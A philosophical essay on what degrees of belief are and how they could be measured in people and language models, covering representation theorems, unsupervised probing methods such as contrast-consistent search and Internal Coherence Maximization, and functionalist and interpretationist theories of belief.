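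Someone who thinks credences merely summarise preferences can deny that the farmers differ. Edward Elliott's *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* calls this view constructivism and contrasts it with realism, on which credences are psychological states that help to cause preferences. Constructivism has trouble explaining why news of a failed harvest would surprise Sam more than Ruth. Meacham and Weisberg, following Christensen, note that beliefs are connected to emotions, perception and memory as well as to preference. A realist can use these connections to tell the farmers apart, for instance by finding out which forecasts Sam has read. Interpreters who look for the beliefs that make most sense of a person can also use this evidence.

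### Rescaling and real disagreement

Another reply to Zynda is that his numbers describe the same state of mind as the probabilities, just as 20 °C and 68 °F describe the same temperature. Hájek answers that coherence means obeying the probability axioms, which Zynda's function doesn't do. Elliott thinks this answer works only if credences have a single correct numerical representation. The axioms apply to one way of representing credences, which aren't themselves numbers.

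Elliott compares credence to length. If we join rods of 2 and 3 metres end to end, we add the numbers to get 5. We could instead give each rod the number 10 raised to its length in metres. The rods would then have the numbers 100 and 1,000, and we would multiply to get 100,000, the number for a 5-metre rod. We would have to rewrite the equations for any physical law that involves length, but the lengths and the laws themselves would stay the same.

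In the simplest case, on Elliott's account, two decision theories are notations for the same thing if they meet two conditions. First, a one-to-one rule must convert degrees of belief in one theory into degrees of belief in the other, and a second such rule must convert utilities. Each rule must be the same for every proposition and every believer. Second, the converted beliefs and utilities must always go with the same preferences as the originals. Zynda's theory meets both conditions, with a rule that multiplies degrees of belief by 9 and adds 1, and utilities that stay the same.

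No such rule turns Ruth's credences into Sam's, because it would have to change her 0.5 to 0.8 for a good harvest and to 0.2 for a failure. A single rule can exchange credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.3 in no rain, but to keep the same choices we would have to multiply the utility of every prize by 7/3 if it rains and 3/7 if it doesn't. A prize that had one utility would then have two. These rival assignments differ on which state is more probable, so they aren't notations for one state of mind.

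Rivals can also assign different credences while agreeing about what is more probable. Suppose Clara has credence 0.25 that a horse will win and pays 25 cents for a $1 bet on it. Dan has credence 0.5 but is cautious, and squares his credences before using them to weigh prizes. If each of his credences is the square root of Clara's, he values every bet as she does. Elliott argues that, in the usual interpretation of such theories, this is a real difference, because Dan's caution is a separate attitude that could change while his beliefs stayed the same. Dan's credences are incoherent, since his credence that the horse will lose is √0.75, or about 0.87, and his credences in winning and losing add up to more than 1. No bookmaker can exploit this, because Dan trades at Clara's coherent prices.

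Zynda suggested that the real features of someone's credences are at most those that all the equally good representations share, and concluded that only their order is real. If representations like Sam's count as equally good, they don't share even an order. Meacham and Weisberg also object that order alone can't explain why some choices are easier than others, which they explain by how far apart the credences are. We wouldn't hesitate between staking a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 and staking it on George W. Bush being an alien, but we might have to think about whether to stake it on Bush or on Dick Cheney being one. Elliott adds that being shared is the wrong test of whether a feature is real. One rod can be twice as long as another even though the two scales for rods don't share addition.

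Stefánsson (2016), in *What Is ‘Real’ in Probabilism?*, defends a view close to Zynda's, on which comparative beliefs are psychologically real, numerical degrees of belief are not, and the basic requirement of rationality applies to the comparisons. Claims such as "twice as likely" can still have meaning on this view, since the gambler's comparisons among four horses were enough to fix every ratio. But there are often too few comparisons to fix the ratios. Two farmers with credences of 0.6 and 0.9 in a good harvest both think it more likely than a failure, and they agree on every other comparison between the two outcomes. If each values money equally whether the harvest is good or bad, the first will pay up to 60 cents for a $1 bet on a good harvest and the second up to 90. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* argues that in some such cases the ratios get their meaning partly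 from how confidence affects preference. A defender of comparative belief could instead add the missing comparisons by asking each farmer to compare a good harvest with the spin of a wheel.

### When the preferences are in doubt

Ruth and Sam have preferences, but with a language model we observe only outputs that look like choices. If rewording a question reverses the model's choice, or if the model picks A over B, B over C and C over A, its choices violate the axioms and the theorem yields no credences. Even if its choices satisfy the axioms, the model could still resemble the cash machine, which we can represent as having aims it doesn't have.

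Even if the model at the kidney clinic has preferences, we may not know what they are. Suppose it is indifferent between ordering a test for a patient and not ordering it. If it regards a missed case as being as bad as a needless test, its credence that the patient is ill is 0.5. If it regards a missed case as four times as bad, its credence is 0.2, because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. We could ask a kidney specialist about their priorities and compare the answer with their training and past conduct. But a model's fine-tuning might have produced either set of priorities, and its own account of them is as uncertain as its stated probabilities.

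The 2:1 bet that the model refused has the same problem. A model with credence 0.6 in the disease would still refuse the bet if it valued a point more than three times as much when the patient was well as when the patient had the disease. Those values would be strange, but the refusal alone doesn't rule them out.

Experimenters can try to fix the utilities by stating them in the prompt, for instance by telling the model that it will lose four points for a missed case and one for an unnecessary test. This works only if the model adopts those values, which is a further assumption about its preferences. Any test that relies on known utilities therefore checks several assumptions at once. If a model's choices don't match its stated probabilities, the probabilities may be insincere, the model may have ignored the points, or it may not maximize expected utility.

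## Coherence tests applied inside a network

Reading a model's activations requires no assumption about what the model values, but researchers must still decide which pattern in the activations, if any, is a belief. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do this using coherence alone. They reasoned that if a network represents whether statements are true, it must represent a statement and its denial as having opposite truth values, and that few other features are likely to behave this way. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for such a feature without using correct answers or the model's own answers.

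### How contrast-consistent search works

CCS begins with a set of yes-or-no questions. For each question, the researcher makes a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations for both texts. The texts differ most obviously in their last word. To remove that word's effect, the researcher subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from the activations of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts.

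A probe then takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a number between 0 and 1, which should be high if the text is true. Call the probe's outputs p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average, over all the pairs, of the loss

L = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two outputs sum to 1. The second term, the confidence loss, is zero only when one of the outputs is 0. Without the second term, a probe could reach zero loss by returning 0.5 for every input.

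Suppose the probe returns 0.8 for "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.3 for "Are cats mammals? No". The loss is (0.8 − 0.7)² + 0.3² = 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Some perfectly coherent outputs have a higher loss than this incoherent pair. The loss is 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.16 for 0.6 and 0.4. For 0.99 and 0.01 it is only 0.0001, so training pushes the outputs towards 0 and 1 whatever the model's credences are. For this reason, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) concludes that CCS could at best reveal full beliefs.

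To answer a question, the probe averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.75 for the cats. Swapping the two outputs for every question leaves the loss unchanged, so training can't determine whether an average above 0.5 means "yes" or "no". Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the correct answers and reported the better one.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after a correction for favouring one answer, and a probe trained on correct answers reached 83.7%. CCS also kept its accuracy when Burns and colleagues put a series of absurd answers at the start of the prompt, which reduced the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%. Correct answers at the start had a similar effect, so the drop may show only that the unusual prompt confused the model, not that the model knew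 better than it answered.

Burns and colleagues also tried principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most. It was right 70.1% of the time, even though it doesn't require the two outputs to sum to 1. Most of CCS's success may therefore come from the contrast pairs rather than the coherence condition.

### The theorems of Farquhar and colleagues

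In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove that the CCS loss is compatible with any set of answers. By their first theorem, for any function *h* that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, there is a probe with zero loss whose answer to every question *q* is *h*(*q*).

The proof uses the probe that returns p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q). The two outputs sum to 1, so the consistency loss is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence loss is also zero. The probe's answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which both equal h(q), so the answer is h(q).

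Suppose we choose the labels for three questions by tossing a coin.

| Question | Correct answer | Coin's label *h* | p⁺ | p⁻ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | No | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Is Riga in Estonia? | No | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

This probe gets two of the three questions wrong and has a perfect loss. There are eight ways to label three questions, and each has a perfect probe. CCS imposes no condition that links one question to another, so we can swap the values of a statement and its denial for any question we like, much as we reshuffled Omar's atoms without making his credences incoherent. (In practice a probe's outputs never quite reach 0 or 1, so its loss can only come very close to zero.)

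The second theorem covers imperfect probes. For any probe and any set of answers, another probe gives those answers and has the same loss as the first. To construct it, we replace each of the first probe's two outputs with 1 minus that output wherever the first probe's answer differs from the chosen one. For example, 0.8 and 0.3 become 0.2 and 0.7, and both pairs have sums that differ from 1 by 0.1. The theorem requires a corrected confidence loss that treats outputs near 1 the same way as outputs near 0. In this example, the original confidence loss would fall from 0.09 to 0.04, while the corrected one stays at 0.04.

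Farquhar and colleagues stress that these results prove only that such probes exist. A probe that takes a weighted sum may be unable to express some of them, and training may not find the others. The probe that training finds depends on its inductive biases, the tendencies that lead a learning procedure to one solution when several fit equally well. These biases can depend on the prompt, the training algorithm and the model. They might favour a probe that detects the model's knowledge, but the loss gives no reason to expect this. The theorems are therefore compatible with CCS's good results, but they undermine the explanation that CCS works because truth is coherent.

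### What the probes learned

Farquhar and colleagues then tested which features the probes learn in practice. They used Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, and two versions of Google's T5, one fine-tuned to follow instructions. They compared CCS with PCA and a clustering method, using 50 random seeds for each. A probe with random weights gave a lower limit for accuracy, and one trained on correct answers gave an upper limit.

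With ordinary prompts, all three unsupervised methods could accurately classify film reviews as positive or negative from Chinchilla's activations. Farquhar and colleagues then added "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is no better than guessing. PCA and clustering mostly sorted the prompts by the added word, and a substantial number of the CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy. The probe trained on correct answers could still find the sentiment of the reviews, so the activations still contained it. The T5 model fine-tuned on instructions was less affected, though some of its CCS probes also learned the random word.

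A more realistic version introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews with whom everyone agrees. Each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from Alice that the review was positive or negative. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the sentiment of the review poorly. With the fine-tuned T5, the effect was similarly clear only when Alice repeated her opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected only whether Alice's word, "positive" or "negative", matched the word at the end of the prompt, rather than what Alice believes.

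In another experiment, Alice's opinion was only implicit. The prompt gave examples in which Alice, an anti-capitalist, deliberately misclassified texts about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla predicted Alice's wrong answers about companies, while CCS still did well on other topics. This result is harder to interpret than the others because each text in a contrast pair ended with a report of Alice's answer, such as "Alice says 'Choice 1'". A probe that detected whether that report was true would also predict Alice's answers.

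Levinstein and Herrmann found that CCS can fail without any added distraction. They used Meta's LLaMA 30b and contrast pairs of simple sentences and their negations. The probes had losses of 0.013 or less, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%, and 50% is the lowest possible score because researchers report the better of the two readings. In two of the three layers they examined, the probes had learned which sentence contained the negation, even though subtracting the averages should have hidden this.

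### Rivals that resemble truth

A careful researcher can keep random words out of the prompts, but it is harder to exclude features that closely resemble truth. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest that a probe might find "true and easily verified" or "believed by most Westerners". For any statement *x* and property P, they note that

Pr(x and P(x)) + Pr(not-x or not-P(x)) = 1

because the second claim is the negation of the first. A probe that reads the first claim from a statement and the second from its denial therefore passes the CCS test.

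Such a probe has to treat statements and denials differently. Suppose it detected "true and easily verified" in both. Nobody can easily verify that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, or that it isn't, so the probe would return 0 for both and fail the test. The CCS loss doesn't require a probe to apply the same criterion to both texts, but we could try to enforce this by adding logical constraints.

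Suppose we also require the labels for "A and B" and "A or B" to follow from the labels for A and B. Of the 16 ways to label these four sentences true or false, only four meet this requirement, one for each combination of truth values for A and B. The feature "true and easily verified" now fails if it applies to every sentence in the same way. For example, we can easily verify that the number of stars is either even or odd, but not which, so the feature labels the "or" statement true and both of its parts false.

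"Believed by most Westerners" fails too, even if each person is perfectly consistent. If one of three people believes both A and B, another believes only A, and the third believes only B, then most of them believe A and most believe B, but only one believes "A and B".

Conditionals don't add much. If "if A then B" means "not-A or B", its label follows from the labels of A and B. We could include conditionals that depend on facts about the world, such as "if Riga is in Latvia, then it is in Europe", and require the label "true" for them. But then we would be supplying correct answers, and CCS was meant to work without them.

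The alternatives to truth that pass the coherence tests also obey the rules of logic. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of being true at some other possible world, which follows the same rules for "and", "or" and "not" as being true at ours. Each of the four labellings that met our requirement describes a possible world, but only one describes the actual world. The opinions of a consistent person with many false beliefs would also pass.

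Some graded rivals to credence also pass the coherence tests, such as the share of people who believe a sentence. Among our three people, 2/3 believe A, 2/3 believe B, and 1/3 believe both. Everyone believes "A or B", and 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, as the axioms require. If everyone has a consistent opinion on every sentence, the share of believers is always coherent, because it is an average of possible states. The confidence loss in CCS would penalise a share of 2/3, but a method for finding graded credences would have to drop that loss.

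Richer logic would still be useful. Burns and colleagues point out that it could determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", because if A and B have opposite truth values, "A and B" must be false. Farquhar and colleagues expect that stronger consistency conditions would also exclude trivial features such as the random words. But they expect language models to represent the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people, because doing so helps to predict text, and these features could pass the new tests. Burns has suggested that such features would be few enough to list, and that the model's own knowledge could then be picked out. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, since language models can represent very many features.

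### Adding mutual predictability

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use coherence in a different way. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), doesn't train a probe. Instead, it searches for true-or-false labels for a set of statements that maximise the score

U = α × (sum of log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labels)) − (number of inconsistencies)

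Here yᵢ is the label of statement xᵢ, P is the probability the model assigns to that label given all the other labelled statements, and α is a weight. The sum measures mutual predictability, which is how well the model predicts each label from the rest. The search starts by labelling a few statements at random, typically eight. It then repeatedly picks a statement, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps a change that raises the score and occasionally keeps one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck.

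Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements. The first is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and the second is the reverse. The other two are opposite claims about hacking unit tests and writing correct code. Consistency requires opposite labels within each pair, which leaves four possible labellings. One favours honesty and hacking, and another favours lying and correct code. Neither follows a single idea, so the labels of one pair don't help the model predict those of the other. The remaining labellings are the intended one and its exact reverse. The model assigns a higher probability to the intended one because of what it has learned about harmlessness, which can't be derived from logic.

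ICM works much better than CCS on standard tests. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Llama models fine-tuned on ICM's labels were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 92.0% after fine-tuning on correct labels and 63.0% for CCS probes. For checking solutions to maths problems, the corresponding figures were 77.0%, 78.1% and 67.0%.

Mutual predictability seems to account for most of this success. On TruthfulQA, removing the consistency condition made the results only moderately worse. On a task comparing two responses to a user, the search without this condition almost always gave every statement the same label, which makes the labels easy to predict but useless. Wen and colleagues conclude that consistency mainly prevents such failures.

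ICM therefore assumes that the concept that makes the labels most predictable to the model is the one the researcher wants. Wen and colleagues tested a case where this is false, asking which of two poems was better in a dataset where the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model had no reason to connect the sun with quality. Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as an answer to the problem of rival features, but the opinions of a consistent character could also score well on it, since someone who knows a few of a conspiracy theorist's opinions can often predict the rest.

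*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption on Llama 3.1 models, using CCS, PCA and a substitute for ICM that needs less compute, in which a model repeatedly relabels examples using its own earlier labels. Adding a character's agreement to a randomly chosen solution to each maths problem lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation usually changed it by less than 5 points, and changing the tense by less than 2. The paper suggests that the character's agreement is more salient to the model.

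Another test used statements that had both a factual label and a political one. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, almost every method's labels matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. Combining CCS with correct answers from an easier task (comparing the sizes of numbers) didn't reliably solve these problems. That approach replaces the assumption about salience with the assumption that whatever distinguishes true from false in the easy task also does so in the hard one.

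### Probes with a third answer

The methods Canavan and colleagues tested were also about as confident about political value judgements as about solutions to maths problems. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that a probe needs a third answer for statements that the model's knowledge neither supports nor contradicts. They blame the lack of one on the assumption that the probabilities of a statement and its denial sum to 1. But someone with no evidence either way can coherently give 0.5 to each. Under their own definition, a statement belongs to the third class when both probabilities fall below a threshold, so a statement with these credences would qualify at a threshold of 0.9. CCS excludes such credences through its confidence loss, not through the assumption that the probabilities sum to 1.

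Their method trains three probes and combines their results. One separates true statements from all the rest, another does the same for false statements, and the third for statements that are neither. The method also examines every token of a statement, since the last one may not carry the relevant information. For statements that are neither true nor false, they invented names that a model is very unlikely to have seen, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Across 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, ordinary two-way probes often confidently classified such statements as true or false, even with an added procedure that let them abstain. The new probes did much better, including on subjects they weren't trained on. Their directions for truth and falsehood weren't exact opposites, so a single scale from false to true may be too simple to describe what these networks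 represent.

These probes are supervised, so, like the clinic's probe, they depend on human labels, which can include knowledge the model lacks. In an example from Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, a model may never have learned where Bissau is, even though a map shows that it isn't in Congo. Their method guarantees that its set of possible answers contains the correct label with a chosen probability, but the correct label is the human one, which may not match what the model believes.

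The third class also requires the assumption that statements about invented things can stand in for everything the model doesn't know. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that this needs more testing. A probe could do well on their data by detecting unfamiliar names rather than a lack of support for the statement. A statement such as "The number of trees in Riga is even" would help to distinguish the two, because its words are familiar but the model is very unlikely to know whether it's true.

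## Belief defined by the role it plays

To decide whether a probe has found a belief, we need an account of what makes a state a belief. Functionalists say it is the state's role, meaning what causes the state, how it interacts with other states, and what it causes. We also classify hard drives by their role, unlike cubes, which we classify by shape. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a hard drive can be plastic or steel and use magnetic tape or lasers, as long as it exchanges data with a computer in the right way.

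### The three relations

Functionalists usually describe the role of belief with three causal relations, which hold typically but not without exception:

- Evidence produces beliefs. Someone who looks at a red shirt in good light comes to believe that it is red.
- Beliefs combine in inference. Someone who believes that Riga is in Latvia and that Latvia is in Europe will, on reflection, come to believe that Riga is in Europe.
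- Beliefs and desires together produce action. Someone who wants to stay dry and believes that an umbrella will keep them dry will intend to take one, unless they want something else more.

The encyclopedia also lists sincere assertion, but we can treat that as an action by someone who wants to tell others what they believe.

Ramsey concentrated on action. He called the degree of a belief a causal property of it, roughly "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, makes this more precise with a formula for a bet that pays $1 if *p* is true and nothing otherwise:

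Cr(p) = (U(bet) − U($0)) / (U($1) − U($0))

If we set the utility of nothing at 0 and that of $1 at 1, the credence equals the utility of the bet, as in Ramsey's method. Real people probably don't follow this exactly, so Elliott doesn't offer it as a definition. But almost every formal theory of decision includes something close to it, and Elliott thinks the link with preference explains why we can measure belief in numbers.

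*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes a similar point about mass, which we can measure because a heavier object is harder to lift and pulls down its side of a balance. If the strength of a belief were instead a feeling of conviction, it would be hard to explain why that feeling should be strongest for every logical truth, or why it should guide anyone's choices.

Ramsey himself moved away from the psychological reading. His 1929 postscript, *Probability and Partial Belief*, treats subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

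### Why one belief has no behaviour of its own

In 1957 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm raised what became the standard objection to defining beliefs by outward behaviour. Someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if they want to stay dry and think the umbrella will help. Someone who likes getting wet leaves it at home, and someone who expects sunshine may take one for shade. Adding "and wants to stay dry" to the definition would mean using one mental state to define another. Desire has the same problem, because the wish to stay dry leads people to take umbrellas only when they expect rain.

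Lewis's solution is to define all these states together. We write down our common-sense claims about beliefs, desires and behaviour, then replace each mental term with a placeholder. A very small version would be that there are states X and Y such that dark clouds typically cause X, being cold typically causes Y, and X and Y together typically cause people to pick up umbrellas. Whatever state fills the place of X is the belief that it will rain, and whatever state fills the place of Y is the desire to stay dry, though the sentence mentions neither belief nor desire.

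A full definition would need many more such platitudes. Lewis (1974) says in *Radical Interpretation* that something counts as a person's system of beliefs, desires and meanings if and only if it more or less conforms to our common-sense theory of persons. He excludes scientific discoveries from the definition because including them would change the subject.

### Four positions on an alien

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Rudolfo, an alien who becomes a tax lawyer and football fan in the United States and behaves just as a human would. Suppose we discover that nothing inside Rudolfo represents the date tax returns are due. Does he believe they are due on April 15?

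Interpretationists say yes, because on their view a system has the beliefs that the best rationalising interpretation of its behaviour assigns to it. Daniel Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting behaviour. We can predict a diver's path from the laws of physics, a jogger's rising pulse from what the heart is for, and a person's actions by ascribing beliefs and desires to them and assuming they will act rationally. Dennett calls the third taking the intentional stance. If Heddy boards up her windows, stocks up on food and makes certain phone calls, ascribing to her the belief that a hurricane is coming reveals a pattern we would miss if we used only physics and physiology. For Dennett, having beliefs consists in showing such patterns. Donald Davidson asks whether we could, in principle, work out a speaker's unfamiliar language by ascribing beliefs and desires that make sense of what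 they say and do. Rudolfo meets both Dennett's condition and Davidson's.

Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react as if it were true. Early versions counted only outward behaviour, so they had trouble accounting for the belief of a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong and carefully hides it. Eric Schwitzgebel also counts private reactions, such as feeling surprise, drawing conclusions and speaking silently to oneself. The Muscovite has many of these, and so does Rudolfo if his inner life resembles ours. If Rudolfo has no inner life, he has only some of the relevant dispositions. *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (Moore and Botterill, 2023) argues that Schwitzgebel's changes don't rescue dispositionalism.

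Representationalists answer no, because they hold that a belief requires an internal state with the same content. In Jerry Fodor's version, believers have sentences in an inner "language of thought", which they can call up for reasoning and planning. Fodor's evidence is that anyone who can think that Mengzi repudiated Gaozi can normally also think that Gaozi repudiated Mengzi, as we would expect if thoughts have parts that can swap places.

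Other representationalists compare beliefs to maps. Moving a mountain on a map immediately changes its distance from everything else, but changing one sentence leaves the others unchanged until someone works out what follows. However, it is easier to explain how people come to have inconsistent beliefs if beliefs are like sentences. Schwitzgebel, quoted by Downes (2025), objects that representationalism commits us to too much about how minds work and treats "a cartoon sketch of the mind" as real.

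Primitivists don't define belief, so they have no definition to apply to Rudolfo. His behaviour is good evidence that he has beliefs, and the missing representation may be evidence that he doesn't, but neither is conclusive.

### The case for leaving credence undefined

Eriksson and Hájek (2007) arrive at primitivism about credences in *What are degrees of belief?* by rejecting the main alternatives. They reject de Finetti's reduction of credences to betting behaviour because a Zen monk could have credences without betting.

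Eriksson and Hájek attribute to Richard Jeffrey the more modest view that bets measure credences the way thermometers measure temperature. This view allows for a monk whose credences can't be measured by bets. But it doesn't explain what a credence is, and we need some idea of that before we can judge whether bets measure it well. Eriksson and Hájek argue that without such an account, we can't show that credences ought to obey the laws of probability.

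Ramsey, Lewis and Patrick Maher instead analyse credences through preferences in general and their place in decision-making. But the monk has no preferences either. Konek's *Comparative Probabilities* describes a view on which two people in a state of nirvana could be indifferent among all prospects and still disagree about what is more likely. For example, one monk could be confident that the mountain across the valley is Everest and another that it is K2, yet their preferences would be the same.

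Eriksson and Hájek conclude that we should take "degree of belief" as a primitive concept on which to build our best theory of rational belief and decision. Elliott replies that the monk example refutes only the view that credences are nothing more than a person's preferences at a given time, and doubts that many people have ever held that view. An account can connect credence closely with preference and still allow for the monk.

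Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, shows how with the example of a pocket calculator. In one model of calculator, a certain hardware state is the state of having the number 6099241494 in register 17. If a defective calculator entered this state without the usual effects, we would still say that the number is in register 17, because of what the state usually does in calculators of that model. Similarly, the monk may be in a state that would lead most people to bet on Everest. That state counts as confidence that the mountain is Everest, even though it doesn't lead the monk to do anything. Lewis accepts the slightly odd consequence that what one person believes depends partly on how states of the same kind work in other people.

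This seems a good answer to the monk, although it wouldn't help with a being unlike any other. Primitivism can accommodate such a being, but gives us less guidance about which of its states are credences. Philosophers also disagree about which concept should be basic. Easwaran (2015), in *Dr. Truthlove*, starts from full belief and treats credences as a summary of which propositions someone believes and how they value being right and avoiding error. Suppose a true belief is worth 1 and a false one is worth −4. Believing a proposition whose probability is *p* is then worth *p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 4 on average, which is positive when *p* is above 0.8. If someone believes all and only the propositions that some probability function puts above 0.8, that function summarises their beliefs, even if nothing in their mind corresponds to its exact numbers.

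### The principle of charity

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history and how his parts affect one another, and must derive what he believes, wants and means. Lewis is asking how the physical facts determine the facts about Karl's mind and language, not proposing a method for psychologists. He offers six principles that a correct interpretation must satisfy as well as possible. One of them, the Rationalization Principle, requires that the beliefs and desires assigned to Karl give him good reasons for what he does. Ideally, each of his actions should have the highest expected utility of those available to him.

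This leaves many rival interpretations. Ruth and Sam, for example, make the same choices, although Ruth has credence 0.5 in a good harvest and Sam has 0.8. Interpreters therefore also use the principle of charity. Lewis quotes Davidson's version, in which the interpreter tries to find Karl consistent, "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", judged by the interpreter's own view of what is true and good. If we think that a good harvest has a probability of 0.5, this version favours attributing credence 0.5 to both farmers, unless something else counts against it.

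Lewis thinks it more charitable to allow for mistakes that we would have made in Karl's place. He requires that some common way of learning from evidence would lead to roughly our beliefs given our evidence, and roughly Karl's given his. He also requires that some common basic values would produce roughly our desires given our beliefs, and roughly Karl's given his. The match is only approximate because training differs. For example, Karl may not have learned to beware of hasty generalisation, or to like raw eel.

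If Sam has heard only a forecast that gives a good harvest an 80% chance, Lewis's version favours a credence of 0.8, even if we have since seen a better forecast. To explain his choices, we must then suppose that money is worth four times as much to him after a failed harvest, which is understandable if he might otherwise go hungry. Charity rules out the rival who was 99% sure of a good harvest, unless something in that farmer's life explains both the near-certainty and the extreme values.

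But a charitable interpreter may assume the rationality that we hoped to discover. Nora, who had credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, bought bets that were certain to lose her money. An interpreter who insists on coherent credences would assign her 0.5 and 0.5, and attribute her purchases to a taste for gambling. Such an interpreter would never find anyone incoherent, so "people have coherent credences" would be a rule of interpretation and not a finding about people. Elliott's *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents* notes a similar limitation of the standard representation theorems, which seem to apply only to agents who are always coherent, and offers a theorem for agents who often aren't.

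Lewis is less strict than this interpreter. His principles require only that credences be coherent enough for us to compare the expected utilities of different acts. If Nora avoids every other kind of gambling, incoherent credences may explain her purchases better than a taste for risk. Charity therefore lets us discover particular lapses against a background of reasonable beliefs. We can't use it to show that the background is reasonable, because we assumed that from the start. Lewis also doesn't specify how much irrationality we may ascribe before the interpretation fails.

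### A lookup table, a teacher and a thermostat

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length. If each message to the machine is one of a million sentences, there are 10¹²⁰ possible conversations with twenty such messages. The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody could build the machine, but we can ask whether it would have beliefs.

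An interpretationist who considers only behaviour should say that the machine would have beliefs, because its answers are as easy to rationalise as a person's. Dennett accepts a similar consequence for sufficiently sophisticated chess machines. A functionalist can say that it wouldn't, because its inner states don't interact in the right way. Its replies to "Which country is Riga in?" and "Is Riga in Europe?" are separate entries, so an engineer could change the first without affecting the second. No single state of believing that Riga is in Latvia contributes to both answers. Most representationalists would agree with the functionalist, since the machine stores sentences but never uses them as premises. On Schwitzgebel's account, the machine is disposed to give the right answers but not to draw conclusions privately or feel surprise. A primitivist could deny that it has beliefs, but couldn't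 use a definition of belief to show this and would need another argument.

A person's actions can also conflict with what they say. Suppose a teacher sincerely says that the girls and boys in her class are equally good at mathematics, but she always gives the hardest problems to boys and is surprised when a girl solves one. Schwitzgebel would treat this as in-between belief, in which someone has some of the relevant dispositions and lacks others. A representationalist could say that she has two conflicting representations, one governing what she says and the other how she teaches.

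Lewis's principles support different answers here. Under his Manifestation Principle, what people can be brought to say should normally express what they believe, while the Rationalization Principle favours a belief that explains how she teaches. His preferred method starts from all of a person's behaviour and gives speech no special weight, so her conduct would probably count for more than what she says. Eriksson and Hájek's view allows a third possibility, that she has a high credence in equality but it doesn't guide her.

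A thermostat has an internal state that is caused by low temperatures and switches on the heating. We could describe the thermostat as believing that the room is cold and wanting it to be warm. On Dennett's account, this description would add nothing, because we can already predict what the thermostat will do from what it is for. A functionalist can point out that the state doesn't combine with others in inference and always has the same effect. A dispositionalist would say that the thermostat has almost none of the pattern of dispositions that makes up a belief.

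The representationalist Fred Dretske considers a similar case in nature. Some marine bacteria contain magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets guide them downwards, away from surface water whose oxygen is toxic to them. Dretske thinks the magnets represent the direction of safer water, but that the bacteria don't have beliefs, because beliefs require an integrated set of such representations, acquired partly by learning. He regards exactly how rich the set must be as a question of terminology.

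### Objections to defining belief by its role

One objection is that the role is too easy to fill. If a state only has to respond to the world and affect behaviour, thermostats have beliefs. The natural reply is to require more, such as inference, learning, surprise and sincere speech. But a role described in such detail may exclude infants, animals or aliens only because they differ from adult humans. Lewis defines the role using only common-sense platitudes, which keeps details of the human brain out of the definition, but these platitudes are still about persons.

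Functionalists can reduce both problems by requiring each belief to interact with other states and respond to evidence, whatever senses or language the system uses. A system can still fill this role more or less fully, and I see no reason to expect a sharp boundary.

The role a belief plays may also fail to determine its content. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* traces this worry to the philosopher W. V. Quine. Davidson and Dennett accept that when two incompatible interpretations are equally good, there may be no fact about which is correct.

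Lewis accepts some indeterminacy too. When a person is confused, there may be no interpretation that satisfies every principle, and several compromises may be equally good, as perhaps with the teacher. But he refuses to believe that two interpretations that attribute different beliefs could both satisfy all the principles perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he would only conclude that we had overlooked a principle. He calls this a credo and doesn't argue for it.

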